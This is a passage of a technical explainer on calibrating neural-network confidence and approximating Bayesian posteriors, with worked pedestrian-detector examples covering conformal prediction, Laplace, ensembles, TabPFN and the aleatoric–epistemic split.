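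*Bayesian Confidence Calibration for Epistemic Uncertainty Modelling* (2021) applies this method to object detectors, with wide normal priors on the correction's parameters. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so the method fits a simpler distribution to it (*variational inference*). This gives a range around each corrected confidence. The range shows how precisely the labels determine the correction for detections with that confidence, position and size, not the network's uncertainty about a particular image. The method must also draw many samples for each prediction, which *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) found took too much computation for models that label every pixel.

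A point estimate is enough when the calibration model has one or two parameters, there are thousands of relevant labels, and the decision threshold is well away from 0% and 100%. Computing the posterior is worthwhile if labels are scarce or the decision depends on very small probabilities.

### Bayesian binning and Gaussian processes

Both of these methods let the correction take almost any shape and use a prior to keep it from fitting noise. *Bayesian binning into quantiles* (BBQ) starts from the simplest correction, which replaces each output with the observed frequency in its bin. That frequency depends on where the bins are, so Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, average over many ways of drawing them. With 1,000 labels, they consider binnings with 1 to 100 bins, each holding an equal number of cases. BBQ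 gives every bin a weak Beta prior and weights each binning in proportion to its *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed labels averaged over these priors.

To see how the weights work, suppose 20 calibration images have outputs between 80% and 100%, and 15 of them show a person. The images can go in one bin of 20 or two bins of 10, and the priors are uniform for simplicity.

| People in the lower ten | People in the upper ten | Weight of one bin | Weight of two bins | Corrected output for the upper ten |
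|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 9% | 91% | 90% |

In the first row the two halves hardly differ, so the single bin gets most of the weight even though two bins could fit the labels slightly better. In the second row the halves clearly differ, and the weight moves to two bins. The method needs no separate penalty for extra bins, because a binning with more parameters spreads its prior probability over more possible outcomes, so each gets less.

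On 30 real datasets with three types of classifier, BBQ had a significantly lower ECE than Platt scaling, isotonic regression and ordinary binning, but its squared error was no better than that of isotonic regression. Guo and colleagues later found that ordinary binning usually beat BBQ, and in the later CalArena comparison the binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. An ECE calculated from bins favours corrections that use bins, which may explain part of BBQ's early success. A smooth curve is a better first choice for developers who need a correction.

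A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over curves. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) uses one as a prior for the correction. The prior is centred on the straight line that leaves every score unchanged, so the method starts by assuming that the model is calibrated and departs from this only as far as the labels require. It applies the same curve to the score of each class, approximates the posterior over curves by variational inference, and averages the resulting probabilities over 100 draws.

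Each correction was fitted on 1,000 labels. On ImageNet, the method performed about as well as temperature scaling on four networks and better on the other nine. The expected calibration errors (ECEs) below are for three of these networks.

| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| InceptionV4 | 3.2% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 7.0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |

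InceptionV4 was already fairly well calibrated, and temperature scaling made its calibration worse. The Gaussian process method did not make it worse, which Wenger and colleagues attribute to the method's prior. They used 100 bins to measure calibration error, so every value they report is partly due to chance, and the differences between values are more informative than the values themselves.

They also tried using the average curve instead of averaging the probabilities over the posterior. This made prediction faster and had practically no effect on the ECE. In these tests, the benefit came from the flexible curve and the sensible prior, and a point estimate of the curve would have been enough. For two-class problems like the pedestrian detector, they recommend a simpler method.

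### Subgroups with few labels

A single correction adjusts confidence the same way for day and night. Separate corrections avoid this, but each is fitted to fewer labels. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise that gives each group its own parameters, all drawn from a shared distribution. The fewer labels a group has, the less its parameters depend on its own data and the closer they stay to those of the other groups.

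Suppose the detector is about 90% confident on a set of images from three conditions. The shared distribution for its accuracy is Beta(17, 3), which has a mean of 85% and carries as much weight as 20 labelled images.

| Condition | Images | Right answers | Raw accuracy | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,000 | 1,760 | 88% | 88% |
| Night | 200 | 140 | 70% | 71% |
| Snow | 10 | 5 | 50% | 73% |

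The shared distribution hardly affects the estimates for day and night, but it raises the snow estimate by 23 percentage points. That is reasonable if snow resembles the other conditions, since five errors in ten images could be bad luck. But if the detector is right only half the time in snow, the estimate is dangerously high. The 95% credible interval for snow runs from 56% to 87%, and a cautious developer would use the lower end until more snow images are available. In a full hierarchical model, the analyst also estimates the shared distribution from the data, so the more alike the groups look, the more strongly it pulls their estimates together.

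*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) uses such a model to compare a classifier's performance between groups such as men and women. The model gives each group its own three-parameter beta calibration curve, and these curves closely matched the observed frequencies on four datasets. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) notes that earlier papers proposed and tested methods. It instead studies the best accuracy that any method could guarantee with a few labels per group.

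There is also a practical limit, because the vehicle must detect a condition before it can correct for it. It can detect darkness and apply a night correction, but it can't apply a special correction to images of wheelchair users without first detecting that a wheelchair user is there.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out labels, but it produces a range or a set of answers instead of a corrected probability. Its guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, describe the standard procedure, which they use for models that predict the forces on atoms. For a detector that estimates the distance to a person, with an uncertainty σ for each estimate, it has three steps:

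1. For each of n calibration images, calculate the score |estimated distance − true distance| / σ.
2. For a target coverage of 1 − α, multiply (n + 1) by (1 − α), round up to a whole number k, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
3. For a new image, report the estimated distance plus or minus q × σ.

With 99 images and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 2.1, the range for a person at an estimated 20 metres, with a σ of 1 metre, is 17.9 to 22.1 metres. For a person at an estimated 40 metres, with a σ of 3 metres, the range is 33.7 to 46.3 metres.

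The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true distance. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). These bounds hold for any sample size, even if the model or prior is wrong.

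The 90% is an average over both new images and possible calibration sets. Once the developers have drawn their 99 images and fixed q, the long-run coverage is a specific number that they don't know. If no scores tie, it lies between about 83% and 95% for 95% of such calibration sets. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the range for a particular pedestrian has a 90% chance of being right. A Bayesian predictive range does give a probability for the single case, but that probability is only as good as the model and the prior. Ho and colleagues point out that exact coverage for every possible input is infeasible, but developers can get a guarantee for each of a few groups by calculating a separate q for each, if every group has enough labels.

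Conformal prediction combines easily with Bayesian methods because σ can come from a posterior over the network's weights or from the disagreement among several networks. The Bayesian model then determines the ranges' relative widths, and the calibration set determines their overall scale. If every σ is half as large as it should be, q doubles and the final ranges stay the same. If σ is too small only for distant pedestrians, a single q can't fix that, although average coverage is still correct.

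Two recent methods let the scale vary with the input. Ho and colleagues train a small network to predict q for each atom's surroundings. The resulting uncertainties tracked actual errors much better than those from ordinary conformal prediction, but the method loses the formal guarantee. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns hidden groups of cases with similar score patterns, so nobody has to define the groups in advance. Each case gets a partial membership in every group, averaged over a posterior.

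For a yes-or-no question, the score can be one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. If q is 0.75, the detector reports every answer with a probability of at least 25%. When the model assigns 80% to "person", the detector reports only "person". When it assigns 60%, the detector reports both "person" and "empty road", which the vehicle can treat as a reason to slow down.

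### Signs that a correction has failed

An extreme temperature is often a sign of too few labels. A detector with a true error rate of 2% has a 36% chance of getting all 50 calibration images right. If it does, the fitted temperature falls towards zero, and the corrected detector is 100% confident in every answer. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the labels slightly, and a prior on the temperature can have the same effect. Developers can also refit the temperature on random resamples of the calibration set to see how much it varies. A shortage of labels is easier to notice in conformal prediction, where a finite 90% range requires at least nine calibration images and a 99% range at least 99. The number of images can be misleading, though, because 1,000 video frames from ten drives contain much less information than 1,000 unrelated images.

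Labels from the wrong population are harder to detect, since the correction may look excellent on a test set from the same source. Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose people appear in half of the calibration images but in only 10% of images from real roads. If people and empty roads otherwise look the same in both sets, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a person by 1/9. An output of 80% that was correct on the calibration set should be 31% on the road. More labels from the wrong population only narrow the posterior around the wrong correction. Conformal coverage can also fail, because the road images are not exchangeable with the calibration images.

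It is a warning sign if the model's average output on real roads differs clearly from the share of images containing a person in a small labelled sample from those roads. *Unsupervised Recalibration* (2019) uses unlabelled cases to estimate how the share of each class has changed. Its example is an insect classifier used in a forest, where most of the insects are beetles, and in a meadow, where most are butterflies. The method corrects for each place separately and stays close to its prior where it has data on few insects. It would not help if the insects themselves looked different in the new place.

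A correction can also be right on average and wrong for a subgroup, like the first section's 80% outputs, which were too low by day and too high by night. No temperature or other function of the output alone can fix this, because it maps both groups' 80% to the same number. Developers therefore have to repeat the subgroup tests after the correction. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, criticize the single temperature for treating all cases alike, and use two temperatures for different combinations of confidence and uncertainty. That can help if the network's uncertainty is higher for night images. If its uncertainty is the same by day and by night, the correction needs another input that identifies the night images.

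## Computing a posterior over a network's weights

The corrections in the previous section usually treat two images alike if the network gives the same output for both. A posterior over the weights can distinguish them. If the plausible settings of the weights give similar predictions for one image but different predictions for the other, the second prediction deserves less confidence.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

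For one setting w of the weights, the top half of Bayes' rule, likelihood times prior, is as easy to compute as it was for a temperature. The difficulty is the bottom half,

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

which adds up that product over every possible setting. Trying ten values per weight takes 100 evaluations for two weights and 10^100 for a hundred weights, and even tiny image classifiers have thousands.

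Valdenegro-Toro lists linear models as the exception, where exact Bayesian methods work. A toy linear version of the pedestrian detector, with invented numbers, shows what an exact posterior looks like. It has two inputs, head and legs, each 1 if that part is visible and 0 if not. Its score for "person" is w₁ × head + w₂ × legs, and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All 99 training images show both head and legs. Their labels are scores that average 2, with noise of standard deviation 1.

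These data determine the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. The exact posterior for the score is 1.99 ± 0.10 (mean and standard deviation) for a person in full view, and 1.0 ± 0.71 for a person behind a parked car with only the head visible. The second posterior is wider because the training data include no such case.

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so its posterior has no closed-form formula. The posterior also has many separate peaks, partly because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 100 units therefore has about 10^158 equivalent arrangements. These are harmless because they all make the same predictions, but other peaks correspond to networks that fit the training data in different ways and make different predictions for new images.

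Ordinary training finds one peak. The usual training loss is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior:

loss(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

With a normal prior, the second term is the squared penalty from the previous section, which for network weights is called weight decay. Most approximations go further by finding S settings that represent more of the posterior, and then averaging their predictions:

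p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w_s)

### Sampling with gradients

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* draws settings from the posterior without ever computing p(D), because it needs only the loss and its gradient. It treats the loss as a landscape and the current weights as a ball on its surface:

1. Give the ball a random push.
2. Simulate its frictionless path for a fixed number of small steps, using the gradient at each one.
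3. Compare the total energy E (loss plus kinetic energy) at the two ends of the path. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)), and otherwise keep the old ones.
4. Record the weights and repeat.

Real frictionless motion would conserve energy, so any change in energy comes from errors in the simulation, which the third step corrects for. In the long run the recorded settings follow the exact posterior. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Radford Neal applied the method to neural networks in 1995, and researchers now use it as a reference for checking approximations that need less computation.

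Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes far too much computation for most networks. Every small step needs a gradient over the whole training set, so with 1,000 steps per path, 100 samples take 100,000 passes through the data, while ordinary training might take 100. The sampler can also stay near one peak of the posterior for longer than it is practical to run, in which case the samples look stable but miss the other peaks.

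*Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* reduces the cost by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of images and adding noise to each training step:

w_new = w + (ε/2) × g + √ε × z

Here g is the estimated gradient of the log posterior, ε is the step size, and z is fresh standard normal noise. The noise keeps the weights moving instead of settling near a peak of the posterior, and their later values serve as samples. A run takes about as much computation as ordinary training and also needs storage for the samples. The usual version has no accept-or-reject step, so errors from the random batches and the finite step size remain in the samples. Smaller steps reduce these errors but make successive samples nearly identical.

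### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into an optimization. Developers choose a family of simple distributions q(w) and search it for the member closest to the posterior. They can't measure that distance directly, so they maximize the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO) instead:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the average fit to the training data over weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals the prior and grows as they separate. This works because of an identity:

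log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. A divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is also a lower bound on log p(D), the log evidence.

The usual choice of q gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Training draws random weights from these distributions, computes the gradient of the ELBO, and adjusts each mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a weight with a standard normal prior, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A weight that doesn't help fit the data can return to μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the divergence is zero. At μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 the divergence is 2.3, so moving there raises the ELBO only if the expected log-likelihood increases by more than 2.3. The method doubles the number of quantities to train and needs several passes through the network for each prediction.

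The independence assumption is its main weakness. In the toy model, the two weights are individually uncertain, but each nearly determines the other, so their posterior is a long, narrow ridge. Independent normals can't tilt to follow the ridge, and the divergence heavily penalizes any probability outside it. The best fit therefore shrinks to the ridge's width and gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.10. The score for the half-hidden person becomes 1.0 ± 0.10, but the correct spread is ± 0.71. For the person in full view the spread is 0.14, so the approximation assigns less uncertainty to the unfamiliar case than to the familiar one.

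With real networks, q also tends to settle on a single peak. Its starting width can affect which peak it settles on, since a narrow q may get stuck on a minor peak that a wide one would have smoothed over.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that developers have already trained. It places a normal distribution on the peak w* that training found and takes the width from the curvature of the log posterior there:

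q(w) = N(w*, Σ), with Σ = (−∇² log p(w* | D))⁻¹

The sharper the peak, the narrower the distribution. The error rate from the first section is a one-dimensional example. With 8 errors in 100 images and a uniform prior, the posterior peaks at 8%, and its curvature there gives a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval is 2.7% to 13.3%. The exact interval is about 4% to 15%, because the true posterior has a longer tail on the right.

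For the toy linear model, the Laplace approximation is exact. For a network with a million weights, the curvature matrix has 10^12 entries, takes up four terabytes and must also be inverted. Developers therefore simplify it by keeping only the diagonal, which in the toy model gives the mistaken 0.10 again, or by approximating each layer's block as a product of two small matrices. The curvature can also have the wrong sign in some directions, so developers commonly replace the matrix with the *generalized Gauss–Newton matrix*, whose curvature never has the wrong sign.

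Weights drawn from this distribution often predict badly, because the loss of a real network stops resembling a smooth bowl a short distance from the peak. A better procedure replaces the network with a linear approximation around w*:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w*, x) + J(x)(w − w*)

J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The score for image x then has a normal distribution with variance v = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, and no sampling is necessary. If the mean gap between the scores for "person" and "empty road" is m, a standard approximation to the averaged confidence is

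1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

This has the same form as temperature scaling, except that the temperature, √(1 + πv/8), varies from image to image. With a gap of 4, the confidence is 98.2% at v = 0, 92.4% at v = 4 and 81.5% at v = 16, whereas a single fitted temperature would give all three images the same confidence.

The approximation covers only one peak of the posterior. It also depends on the network's parameterization. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next can leave every prediction unchanged, but it changes the curvature and therefore the approximate posterior.

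### Weight averaging and dropout

Two methods need less computation because they reuse randomness already present in training. *Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian* (SWAG) continues training after the network has converged, with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving. It records the weights at intervals and fits a normal distribution to them. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights from this distribution and averages the network's outputs. SWAG needs only one training run, plus storage for perhaps twenty copies of the weights.

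The width of a SWAG distribution depends partly on the learning rate and batch size, neither of which appears in Bayes' rule. Training also moves the weights only in the directions of the gradients. In the toy model, every gradient changes both weights equally, so SWAG records no variation in the difference between them. It would therefore give the half-hidden person half as much uncertainty as the person in full view.

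*Dropout* switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps doing this at prediction time. Developers run the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, average the outputs, and use their spread as the uncertainty. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this amounts to variational inference with an unusual approximate posterior q, in which each random choice of units to switch off gives one setting of the weights. A network that already uses dropout needs no changes, and the only extra computation is the repeated passes.

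The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. If the toy model drops each input 10% of the time, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.45 for the person in full view and 0.32 for the half-hidden one. The order is again wrong. At a fixed dropout rate, a million more training images would not noticeably shrink either figure. Gillis and Trappenberg note that dropout also stays near a single peak of the posterior and tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data.

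### Deep ensembles and whether they are Bayesian

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Each network usually ends on a different peak of the posterior, so the ensemble can reveal disagreements that a normal distribution around one peak would miss. Five networks need five times as much storage as one, and five times as much computation to train and run. Each further network added to the ensemble tends to improve it less.

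Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as a non-Bayesian method. Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that they are better understood as approximate Bayesian averaging. In their view, a good prediction depends on approximating the integral over the posterior, and five points on different peaks may do this better than a hundred points on one peak. Veit Wild and colleagues later connected ensembles more formally to variational inference.

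The argument against treating an ensemble as Bayesian is that the procedure doesn't draw members in proportion to the posterior. Every member counts equally in the average, even if one peak holds far more posterior probability than another. The members' final positions depend on the starting weights and the optimizer, so adding more members makes the average more stable but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the Bayesian answer.

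The toy model supports both sides. Suppose each member starts from a random draw from the prior and trains without weight decay. Training changes only the sum of the weights, so the random difference between the weights remains. The ensemble's spread is zero for the person in full view and 0.71 for the half-hidden one, which nearly matches the exact posterior. This useful disagreement comes entirely from the members' starting points. If the developers add weight decay, which is supposed to represent the prior, the loss has a single minimum. Every member reaches it, so the spread for the half-hidden person also falls to zero.

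*Anchored ensembles* address this by penalizing each member's distance from its own random draw from the prior, instead of from zero. This restores the 0.71 in the toy model. Disagreement within an ordinary ensemble is a useful warning, but agreement among four of five members does not mean the posterior probability is 80%.

Several methods try to get the benefit of an ensemble with fewer resources. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix, which is multiplied, entry by entry, by a small pattern specific to each member. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds only 2,000 numbers to the one million shared weights. Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent evidence that the members are almost identical, which leaves little disagreement to measure.

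### Last-layer methods

A network's earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer combines these into scores. Last-layer methods fix the features and compute a posterior only for the final weights. A network with 512 features and two classes has about 1,000 final weights, so even the full curvature matrix is small. Developers can add a last-layer Laplace approximation to a trained network, or train a variational last layer along with the rest. Either method can give a prediction in a single pass.

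Their weakness is that the features may already have lost the relevant information. If the earlier layers of the toy detector add head and legs together, the last layer has only one weight, which the 99 images determine well. The spread for the half-hidden person is then 0.05, compared with 0.71 under the exact posterior for the original model.

The *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) is designed to prevent this. It constrains the earlier layers so that very different input images still differ at the last layer, and it replaces that layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* that Gaussian processes can give high uncertainty to inputs unlike the training data. SNGP uses this property and needs only about as much computation as one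 ordinary network, but it still represents only one way of fitting the training data.

### Varying only what the data leave open

In the toy model, almost all of the useful uncertainty lies in a direction that the training data do not constrain. The *projected posterior*, a recent method, varies the weights only in such directions.

It uses the same linear approximation around w* as the improved Laplace method. A direction is free if moving the weights along it leaves the approximate prediction unchanged for every training image. For a network that fits its training labels exactly, the posterior is

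q(w) = N(w*, (I − P)/α)

where α is one divided by the prior variance, I is the identity matrix, and P projects onto the directions that do affect training predictions. The weights keep their full prior variance in the free directions and have none in the others. For a linear model with noise-free labels, this is the exact posterior. It gives the toy detector spreads of 0 and 0.71.

The matrix P is too large to store, but developers can sample without it. They draw a random change to the weights and go through the training data in batches, each time removing the part of the change that would alter that batch's predictions. After several rounds, the remaining change has almost no effect on any batch's predictions. When the weights greatly outnumber the training outputs, each round takes about as much computation as one pass of ordinary training. If the outputs outnumber the weights, every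 possible change to the weights may alter some training predictions. For this case, a second algorithm finds the directions of change that affect the training predictions most, stores them in compressed form, and treats all other directions as having no effect.

Experiments compared the sampled version with other posteriors on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives the average log score on test images, where lower is better.

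| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.080 | 0.325 | 0.188 | 0.422 |
| Projected posterior | 0.080 | 0.325 | 0.188 | 0.422 |
| Loss-projected posterior | 1.225 | 1.529 | 0.191 | 2.643 |
| SWAG | 0.064 | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.445 |
| Last layer only | 0.090 | 0.339 | 0.197 | 0.406 |
| Diagonal covariance | 0.129 | 0.922 | 0.187 | 0.465 |

On familiar images, the projected posterior matches the single network to three decimals, while several of the others do worse than the single network. The loss-projected version, which takes less computation and preserves only the loss on each training image, did much worse on three of the four datasets.

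The calibration errors and Brier scores reported for these experiments are hard to interpret and cannot support a claim about calibration. The stated expected calibration error (ECE) for the projected posterior is between 0.70 and 0.79. On MNIST, however, its accuracy was 97.7% and its mean confidence 98.1%, so an ordinary ECE could not exceed about 0.04. The stated Brier scores, from 1.69 to 1.77, are close to the worst possible value of 2.

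The method should help most with unfamiliar images. The experiments tested this by measuring how often a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, where chance is 50%. The compressed algorithm and a Laplace baseline were each limited to the memory needed to store three copies of the weights.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Projected posterior | Laplace baseline |
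|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 94% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 76% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54% | 54% |
| MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 42% | 30% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 26% | 27% |

In the last two rows both methods did worse than chance, so a network trained on digits was usually less uncertain about clothing than about digits. These networks had only 15,000 to 200,000 weights. The projected posterior seems to use limited memory better than this baseline, but it does not yet seem to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably.

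### Choosing a prior over weights

The prior alone determines the uncertainty in any direction of weight space that the training data don't constrain. If the toy model's weights had a prior standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the spread for the half-hidden person would double to 1.41. The spread for the person in full view would stay at 0.10, so no test on people in full view could show which prior is better.

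The standard prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero, mostly because it is convenient. Its effect on predictions is hard to foresee. Suppose the last layer computes a weighted sum of 1,000 features of size 1, and each weight has a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of about 32. Before seeing any data, the model would be more than 99% confident in one answer or the other for 88% of images, even though the prior on each weight looks vague. With a standard deviation of 0.032 per weight, the score would have a standard deviation of 1, which is more reasonable. Developers can check a prior by drawing weights from it and looking at the resulting predictions.

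If a prior and likelihood describe the world correctly, the posteriors from many possible datasets should average to the prior. The standard prior has its highest density where all weights are zero, but hardly any posterior would favour such a network, because it fits almost no real dataset. This suggests that the standard prior does not describe anyone's beliefs about good networks.

Developers can instead choose the prior's width by maximizing p(D), which the Laplace approximation can estimate. Or they can put the prior on the network's predictions rather than its weights, which lets them state directly how smooth or how uncertain they expect those predictions to be. Gillis and Trappenberg think the choice of prior has received too little study.

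### Prior-fitted networks

A *prior-fitted network* avoids the posterior over weights altogether and learns to output the posterior predictive distribution directly. The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions for tables of data. Its developers first write a program that generates artificial datasets, and this program is the prior. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Generate a table from the program and hide some of its labels.
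2. Give the network the remaining rows, with their labels, and ask it to predict the hidden ones.
3. Score the predictions with the log score and adjust the network.

*TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million artificial datasets. The training works because the log score is proper, so the best possible prediction is the true probability of the hidden label given the visible rows. For tables from the program that generates these datasets, that is the posterior predictive probability.

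Suppose the program draws an error rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and then generates 101 answers with that rate. Among all tables with 8 errors in the first 100 answers, the last answer is wrong in 9 out of 102 cases. A network that minimizes the log score will therefore output 8.8%, the figure the first section derived from Bayes' rule.

For a new table, the user supplies the labelled rows as context and gets predictions in a single pass, without changing the weights. *MultiModalPFN* (2026) explains that the architecture makes the order of the rows irrelevant, as it should be for a posterior based on independent cases. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a conventional model, once fitted, can be faster than TabPFN, which processes the training data and makes the prediction together.

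The size limits have risen quickly. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the soft limits that the developers gave for each version.

| Version | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 |

The latest release is version 3.5, described in the technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies versions 3 and 3.5 to explosives and similar compounds, and says that TabPFN has outperformed the previous best models on a wide variety of tabular tasks. Some of these compounds have repeated measurements, so the paper can compare the whole predicted and measured distributions, not just their averages.

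The uncertainty still depends on the prior, which is now a program. *Survival In-Context* (2026) calls the prior the central modelling assumption and builds a new one for survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. If a real table comes from a process that the program would almost never generate, the network's output can be confidently wrong. TabPFN can't replace a camera-based detector, but it could help to correct one, given a table with a row for each held-out image and columns for the detector's score, the brightness and the vehicle's speed.

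### Splitting the uncertainty

After a method produces several plausible predictions for an image, developers often try to split its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (Munich Center for Machine Learning, 2026) explains that this split requires a "second-order" representation, such as a set of probability distributions or a distribution over them.

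The usual split uses *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question with probability p it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero for a certain answer and reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) at 50%. Suppose three settings of the detector's weights remain plausible:

| Posterior probability | Predicted chance of a person | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
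| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.500 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67, and its entropy, the total uncertainty, is 0.634. The weighted average of the three settings' entropies is 0.465. Developers read this as aleatoric because it is the average uncertainty that would remain if the right setting were known. The difference, 0.170 when calculated from unrounded values, is the epistemic part. It equals the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights, which is how much the answer would reveal about the weights on average.

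For numerical predictions, variances can also separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If three equally weighted networks estimate a person's distance as 20, 22 and 27 metres, with variances of 1, 1 and 4, the average variance of 2 is the aleatoric part. The variance of the three estimates, 8.7, is the epistemic part.

The most basic objection, raised in the first section, is that the split depends on the model class. Suppose a detector that judges single frames is shown a grey blob. Half of the many similar blobs in its training data were people, so every plausible setting outputs 50%. The total entropy is 0.693, all of it aleatoric. The developers then add an input for how the blob moves between frames, but they have few training examples of this kind of movement, so two equally plausible settings output 90% and 10%. The average output for the same scene is still 50% and the total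 entropy is still 0.693, but changing the model has made 0.368 of it, more than half, epistemic.

Zero epistemic uncertainty therefore means only that the plausible versions of one model make the same prediction. They may do so because they all lack the same input or share the same mistaken assumption.

The choice of approximation to the posterior also affects these results. If a method misses the least likely of the three settings above and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, the epistemic part falls from 0.170 to 0.062, and the predicted chance of a person rises from 67% to 79%. An approximation that covers only one peak of the posterior can make this kind of error with no sign of it in the output.

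Mutual information can also be small when members disagree about the decision. Two equally likely members that output 60% and 40% favour opposite answers, but their mutual information is only 0.020. Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues proposed averaging the divergence between every pair of members instead. This measure responds more strongly to disagreement, but it has no upper limit, so one member that gives an outcome almost no probability can dominate the average.

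## Why a Bayesian prediction can still be miscalibrated

Bayes' rule guarantees calibration only if the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all correct, and for a neural network they rarely are.

### What the theory promises

Suppose nature draws the parameters θ from the analyst's prior, draws the training data D from the assumed likelihood, and then draws the outcome Y for a new input x in the same way. Write q for the posterior predictive probability P(Y = 1 | x, D). Over many repetitions of this whole process,

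P(Y = 1 | q = p) = E[P(Y = 1 | x, D) | q = p] = E[q | q = p] = p

The first step uses the law of iterated expectation to average Y over all cases with q = p, first within each combination of x and D and then across those combinations. The second step replaces the inner probability with q. The result is the definition of calibration from the first section.

The same proof works within any group of cases defined by x, so a correct model is calibrated on night images as well as overall. The new images don't have to resemble the training images, as long as their labels still follow the assumed model.

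However, the average covers all the values of θ that the prior allows, and developers have only one detector. Suppose the hypothetical pedestrian detector has a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), and its developers test it on 100 images with a uniform prior. Their central 95% credible interval starts at 0.025% if they see no errors and higher if they see any, so it can never contain the true rate. Such intervals still contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time when averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, because a uniform prior gives very little probability to rates this low.

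Predictions have the same problem. After 8 errors in 100 images, the posterior predictive probability of an error is 8.8%. If the true rate is 5% and the developers never update the forecast, about 5% of the next million images will produce errors, even though the prior and likelihood were both correct. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) describe when this can happen to a *coherent* forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must expect to be calibrated. Without this feedback, the forecaster expects calibration on a set of exchangeable events only if they consider the events independent. The detector's errors are not independent in this sense, since each one would raise the estimated error rate. Most networks have fixed weights after training, so they also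 forecast without feedback.

### Dawid's theorem and its critics

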